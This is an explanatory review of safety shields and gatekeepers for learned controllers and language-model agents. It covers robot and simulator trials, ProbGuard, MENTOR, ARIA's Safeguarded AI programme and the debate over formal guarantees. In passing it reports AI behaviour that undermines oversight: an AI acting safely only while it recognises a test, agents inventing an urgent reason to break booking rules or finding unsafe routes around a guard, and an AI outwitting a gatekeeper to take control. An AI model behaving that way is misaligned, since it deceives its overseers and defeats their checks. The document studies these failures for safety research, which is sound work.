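*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) tested a shield built from a learned finite MDP on a simulated mobile phone network with 21 coverage areas and 2,000 users. The agent adjusts the tilt of the antennas. Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal nearby but can leave more distant phones without coverage. To build the MDP, the program keeps only the measurements used in the safety rule, sorts their values into bins and estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's training data. The shield blocks an action if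 its estimated probability of leading to a violation reaches 10%.

Under one rule, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. Under another, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%, and total reward rose by 68.5%. Nikou and colleagues expect that a stricter threshold would prevent more violations. They don't establish how much accuracy the model loses by ignoring the other measurements, so it is unclear how many of the 639 unsafe states came from model errors.

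The specification may also be wrong. Nikou and colleagues describe the first rule as requiring that an antenna never overshoot its area, but the printed formula requires only that it stop overshooting at some point. A shield that enforced the printed formula could therefore allow overshooting.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, instead have an expert write the equations of motion for trains and aircraft and prove a shield safe whenever certain unknown quantities lie within given bounds. The program then uses measurements to tighten these bounds while the machine runs. Each statistical update uses part of a fixed error allowance, so repeated updates don't invalidate the guarantee.

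In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. The train is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its brakes slow it at 1 metre per second squared on level track. If the slope could cancel up to 30% of this braking, the train needs up to 643 metres to stop. If measurements show that the slope ahead cancels at most 10%, it needs at most 500 metres, so the shield can let it accelerate for longer.

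Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one that never tightens its bounds:

| Simulated task | Training crashes without a shield | Reward: no shield | Reward: fixed shield | Reward: adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul goods over a hill by train | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Stop a train on unknown, irregular slopes | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Find a bridge in the dark | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
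| Avoid another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The adaptive shield also recovered most or all of the reward lost under the fixed shield, so missing knowledge caused much of that loss, rather than the safety rule itself. The safety guarantees depend on the expert's equations. The model for the sloped track treats brake strength as known, so the proof would not cover a train whose brakes had weakened on wet rails.

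A shield can reduce accidents just by making an agent do less. *WAtcher* (2026) tests for this with simulated robot arms. Its learned model checks short sequences of proposed actions and rejects those it predicts to be hazardous. Over 80 runs, the check reduced the number with a hazard from 17 to 5. Rejecting the same number of sequences at random reduced it only to 15, so most of the improvement came from choosing which sequences to reject. A version that didn't predict the future reduced it to 10. The arms also completed slightly more tasks with the check than without it.

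In a separate set of 400 runs, a conventional collision check with exact knowledge of the scene's geometry reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11. It reduced the number of times an object lost its support only from 56 to 49, while the learned check reduced that number to 25.

### Physical robots

A limited search of preprints up to November 2026 found no physical trial of a shield computed from a finite abstraction of learned dynamics. The search barely covered energy systems and did not specifically target road vehicles, so such trials may exist. However, researchers have tested related safety filters on real robots.

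*When World Models Lie* reports 480 runs on a physical robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model learned from 500 recorded attempts, 150 of which failed. The researchers replayed recorded commands under four filters and counted the failures each filter prevented and the successes it preserved. The count of preserved successes gives some evidence about over-blocking.

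Under familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, two of the filters prevented few, but the filter that adapts to observed prediction errors and one that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe still worked well. When the researchers then delayed the robot's observations by ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the adaptive one.

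The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available. But the replayed commands couldn't change in response to an intervention, so the trial doesn't show whether a live controller could finish the task afterwards. In a simulation with a live controller, the filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe often made the arm stall.

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on a walking humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall. They trained a neural network on about six minutes of walking data for each controller to predict how the robot's actual motion would differ from its commands. The filter used these predictions to correct the commanded speed 100 times a second.

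With a standard filter that lacked the learned correction, the robot either hit a single fixed obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on how conservative the filter was. With the correction, it passed the obstacle without contact. Outdoors, it avoided pedestrians even when an operator steered it towards them. These trials show that the method can work on a real machine, but Yang and colleagues give no collision counts, so its failure rate can't be estimated from them.

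For comparison, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tested a shield that has no learned dynamics model and applies hand-written rules to laser scanner distances. A physical wheeled robot collided in 27.8% of 18 indoor runs without the shield and in none of 18 runs with it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs in both cases.

At 95% confidence, 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 15% per run. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 collision-free runs, all under the conditions in which the robot will work. A new floor surface or a retrained agent could change the risk, and the earlier runs would then no longer support the bound.

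## Whether shields can serve as gatekeepers for general-purpose AI agents

The satellites, trains and robots in the simulator trials each had a few controls and a narrow job. A general-purpose agent built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, writes text and code, and makes tool calls, which are commands that can make other software send emails, book flights or change databases. Some prominent AI researchers want a component much like a shield to check everything such an agent does.

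### The gatekeeper proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it. The AI can remain a black box, as it can behind a shield.

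Proponents favour this design because testing has limits. Testers can miss rare failures, and an advanced AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A bound calculated from a model also covers untested situations, provided the model describes them accurately.

The proposal also includes a runtime monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If they disagree, a simpler and more trustworthy backup system takes over. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, by contrast, the shield switches off when observations depart from the model.

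Dalrymple and colleagues rank designs for each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need at least level 8. The robust shields built from interval MDPs would reach about level 9, because they calculate a sound upper bound on the risk. World models range from level 0 to level 5. A neural world model such as Dreamer's is at level 1, which covers trained black-box simulators. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Learned shields therefore already have good verifiers, but their world models are weak.

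A footnote in the paper limits the effect of model errors with a bound like the simulation lemma's. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls would need an ε of about one in a million for a guarantee of 99%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still add up over successive periods.

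### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system in a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple directed. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Its guarantees were to be like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI systems in particular applications.

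Dalrymple later cancelled a phase of machine-learning research meant to give AI systems the skills the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the leading models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon gain many of those skills without ARIA's funding.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on machines and infrastructure. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. A gatekeeper restrains only the agents that have to pass through it, so it offers little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

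Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. None of these reasons shows that a gatekeeper can't work. Ammann now aims to make society more resilient to AI. The programme moved £18 million into open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs, and it will first apply them to cybersecurity.

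As of early December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme page lists no finished gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent. Its featured application is pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a certified backup among the programme's possible applications.

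### What a shield needs from a tool-using agent

A shield that computes risks in advance needs a finite set of actions. A language-model agent may have only a dozen tools, but it fills in their arguments with text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token messages. A post-shield needs to evaluate only the message the agent proposes, but to calculate its risk, it must also account for what the agent could do next. Grouping all messages into one action called "send an email" makes the set finite, but then a meeting reminder and an email that leaks a password count as the same action.

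A shield's state has to include everything that determines whether an action is harmful. Deleting a folder does little damage unless it is the only copy, so the state must record whether another copy exists. The harm from sending an email may depend on what the recipient already knows and intends to do.

Adding such facts quickly makes a grid unmanageable. With ten cells per variable, six variables give one million states, and twenty give 10²⁰. Storing one yes-or-no answer for each of the 10²⁰ states would take 12.5 million terabytes. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite abstraction took 17 hours for 51,450 states. At that rate, one million states would take two weeks, and 10²⁰ states would take almost four trillion years.

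The number of combinations grows more slowly with true-or-false facts. Twenty of them give about one million combinations, which a computer can easily store. It is harder to choose twenty facts that separate harmful situations from harmless ones, and to collect enough data on each combination. If the designer leaves out an important fact, the shield merges dangerous states with harmless ones, whatever the size of its table.

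The specification is also harder to write than "never fall off the edge". Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer can substitute something measurable, but a capable agent may satisfy the measure and still cause the harm. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

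Language models can translate written requirements into formal ones, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a standard notation for planning problems were correct in meaning. A mistranslated rule can look well formed, so a shield would enforce it without any sign of a problem.

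Finding a safe backup action is often easier for software than for a robot. An agent writing a report can stop and ask a person, whereas a moving car can't simply switch off its controller. But stopping isn't always safe in software either. If an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, the customer is without that money until someone completes the transfer.

The shield's horizon may have to be very long. An agent can add a security flaw to a program today that an attacker exploits a year later. A shield that looks ahead 100 tool calls would miss the attack unless the specification treats the flaw itself as a violation. That would shorten the horizon needed, but the shield would then have to recognise security flaws.

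### A Markov chain learned from an agent's behaviour

The closest attempt to apply learned finite models to language-model agents is ProbGuard, whose first version had the name Pro2Guard. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build its model in four steps:

1. An expert chooses true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each possible combination is an abstract state.
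2. A program records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. It adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert considers possible.
3. A model checker calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. While the agent works, a monitor looks up this probability. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

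The model is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without a choice of actions. In the stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 cases where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so the chain gives this transition a probability of about 0.17. Because that probability depends on the agent's habits as well as the environment, the chain, unlike an ordinary shield's MDP, can't be used to tell whether a different action would be safer.

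Wang and Wei call their method policy-agnostic because the same procedure works for any agent, but each agent still needs its own chain. If a developer replaces the language model, the old probabilities describe the previous agent. The warnings may also change the agent's behaviour in ways that a chain built from earlier runs doesn't predict.

The main test used simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. For each task, Wang and Wei recorded 30 runs and built a chain from them.

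| Response to a predicted danger | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. This loss doesn't necessarily mean the monitor was over-blocking. Without a monitor, the agent ended about 41% of its runs unsafely, so on a task of average risk its probability of staying safe was about 0.59 from the start, and even a perfect monitor with θ = 0.9 would have stopped it immediately. The work is lost because the monitor acts on what the agent is likely to do and has no safer action to offer it.

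Warnings preserved far more of the work because they let the agent try something else, but the agent can ignore them. With θ = 0.9, the monitor was supposed to allow a risk of at most 10%, yet 14.1% of the runs were unsafe.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor predicted the violations in all seven test scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms in a separate set of safe scenarios, but one of its warnings in the dangerous scenarios came too late to be of much use. It came 0.01 seconds before the violation, and the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for its calculation. At θ = 0.7, all but one of the warnings came at least 13 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

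A theorem bounds the error in the method's calculated probability, but the experiments used too little data for it to apply. To be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, and Wang and Wei used 30. If an accident happens in 5% of runs, there is a 21% chance that a sample of 30 runs includes no accidents of that kind.

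Even with enough runs, the theorem assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Wang and Wei acknowledge that a poor choice of statements can break this assumption and that their bound doesn't cover the resulting error. For example, the three stove statements don't record whether the pot still contains water, which affects the fire risk and may affect the agent's behavior.

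The models are also very small. The largest for which Wang and Wei report computing times has 32 states, one for each combination of five true-or-false statements. The monitor looks up its answer in under 50 milliseconds, so speed isn't the obstacle to using the method on broader tasks.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a given MDP of the environment. A program prompts the language model for an action in each state, and a model checker then calculates the exact risk of the resulting policy. This works only if the language model has no memory of earlier steps and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The method checks the agent in advance, so it doesn't intervene at runtime.

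### Guardrails that enforce written rules

Most guardrails for language-model agents do not model the effects of the agent's actions. They typically check each tool call against a list of rules or use a second language model to evaluate it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building a safety game from a company's written manual.

In one example, an agent books business trips. It must check the distance before booking anything, it may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and it may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked a trip.

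MENTOR first uses language models to translate the manual into temporal logic and into constraints on the arguments of each tool call. A program then solves a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. MENTOR blocks a call if, after making it, the agent could no longer guarantee completing the task within the rules. It also suggests a call that would make progress, because an agent that is only blocked may keep repeating the forbidden call.

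This design partly addresses the problem of infinitely many actions. The game includes only the small set of tools, and a constraint solver checks the arguments when the agent proposes them. The solver can check any text against a rule such as "the class must be economy" without listing every possible text.

In tests on three benchmarks covering eight domains, MENTOR improved compliance more than the other guarding methods did. Small open-weight models with the shield followed the rules better than unshielded commercial models.

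The shield's guarantees depend on language models in two places. The first is the translation of the manual into a specification, where one group of models translates and another generates test cases to find mistakes. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between the two groups doesn't prove that the specification is right. If both misread a rule in the same way, the test will pass. The second is while the agent works, when another language model turns the task and the tool results into the events that the game tracks. If that model records an invented emergency as a real one, the shield will be in the wrong state and may allow the business-class ticket.

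MENTOR also has no learned dynamics or probabilities. It can ensure that an agent follows the booking procedure, but it doesn't predict whether the trip will go well. Simpler guardrails have the same limit, so their success provides little evidence about shields that need an accurate world model.

Blocking individual actions doesn't always make an agent useful and safe. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes an experiment on τ-Bench, which tests agents that use tools to carry out transactions. A guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and the review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so the true figures could be very different.

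### Narrow domains, AI-written models and cheap proofs

Some of these obstacles are smaller when the shield has a narrower job. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. In both cases, the forbidden event is clear. Goodall and colleagues name vehicles, robots, automated trading and power grids as areas that need safe learning. They say it is an open research question whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown.

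Shields are also promising for an agent that works only inside a sealed computer system. The system's own code determines what each command does, so a designer could in principle obtain an exact model without learning one from data. The shield's guarantee would cover events inside the system but not the later use of the agent's output.

People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model specify a set of things a person might do and that the verifier require safety for all of them. Safety games treat the environment player the same way. This approach doesn't need an accurate model of human psychology, but it can cause severe over-blocking, since almost any email could lead to harm if the recipient might do anything with it.

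AI could also reduce the work of building models. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shields are not widely used because building probabilistic models takes expertise and engineering effort. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as readable programs, which human experts could audit. Such programs would be easier to inspect than a neural network, but an auditor may not notice a transition that the language model left out.

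AI has made the most progress on proof. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would soon do much of the specialised work of formal verification. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Researchers are already applying Lean to agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, presents Lean-verified guardrails for tool use.

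Machine-checked proofs work well when the author is an untrusted AI, because the checker can be small and simple. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple notes that an AI can learn to pass a set of test cases without solving the problem, but that a proof has to cover every case. A gatekeeper could therefore accept a proof from an untrusted AI, as long as people have checked the statement being proved.

For shields, though, proof was seldom the main difficulty. For the satellite, building the abstraction took far longer than computing the shield from it, and most of the safety proofs for shields are short. These proofs depend on assumptions such as a complete list of possible transitions, a minimum transition probability or a limit on the complexity of the dynamics. A better theorem prover can't show that these assumptions are true of a particular robot or office.

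### The dispute over guarantees in open environments

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time asking directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't materialise.

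He also argues that a language model has far too many weights to verify. This is a strong objection to proofs about the AI itself, but it doesn't affect shields, which never analyse the weights.

Andrew Dickson gives a longer critique in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His central example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the lander's software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

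Dickson expects formal methods to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. Results for learned shields so far fit this description. For instance, the satellite's formal guarantee covered two minutes in a model with six variables.

Dickson and his critics disagree most clearly about DNA. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, a program would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In a comment published with his post, a critic replies that Dickson is attacking a more ambitious proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since a synthesiser could refuse to make certain pathogens.

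Their paper describes both versions, with one passage on synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens and another on an AI that would verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is convincing against the second. The first is far more realistic because it needs only a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but it would let through a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

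In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison partly supports the sceptics, because drug regulators rely mainly on trials in people and don't require a proof from a model of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee. Interval MDPs do this for probabilities the designer knows are uncertain, but they don't cover possibilities the designer left out of the model.

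Proponents of world models point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. This is an advantage over informal judgement, because other people can criticise a stated assumption. But some assumptions behind learned shields, such as the minimum transition probability, can't be confirmed from data alone.

Their boldest reply is that an AI could take control from humans only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The AI's knowledge might, however, exist only in a neural network that nobody can audit. The gatekeeper's task is also harder than the AI's, because the gatekeeper has to recognise every harmful plan the AI might choose, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can choose one that involves only the parts of the world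 it understands well.
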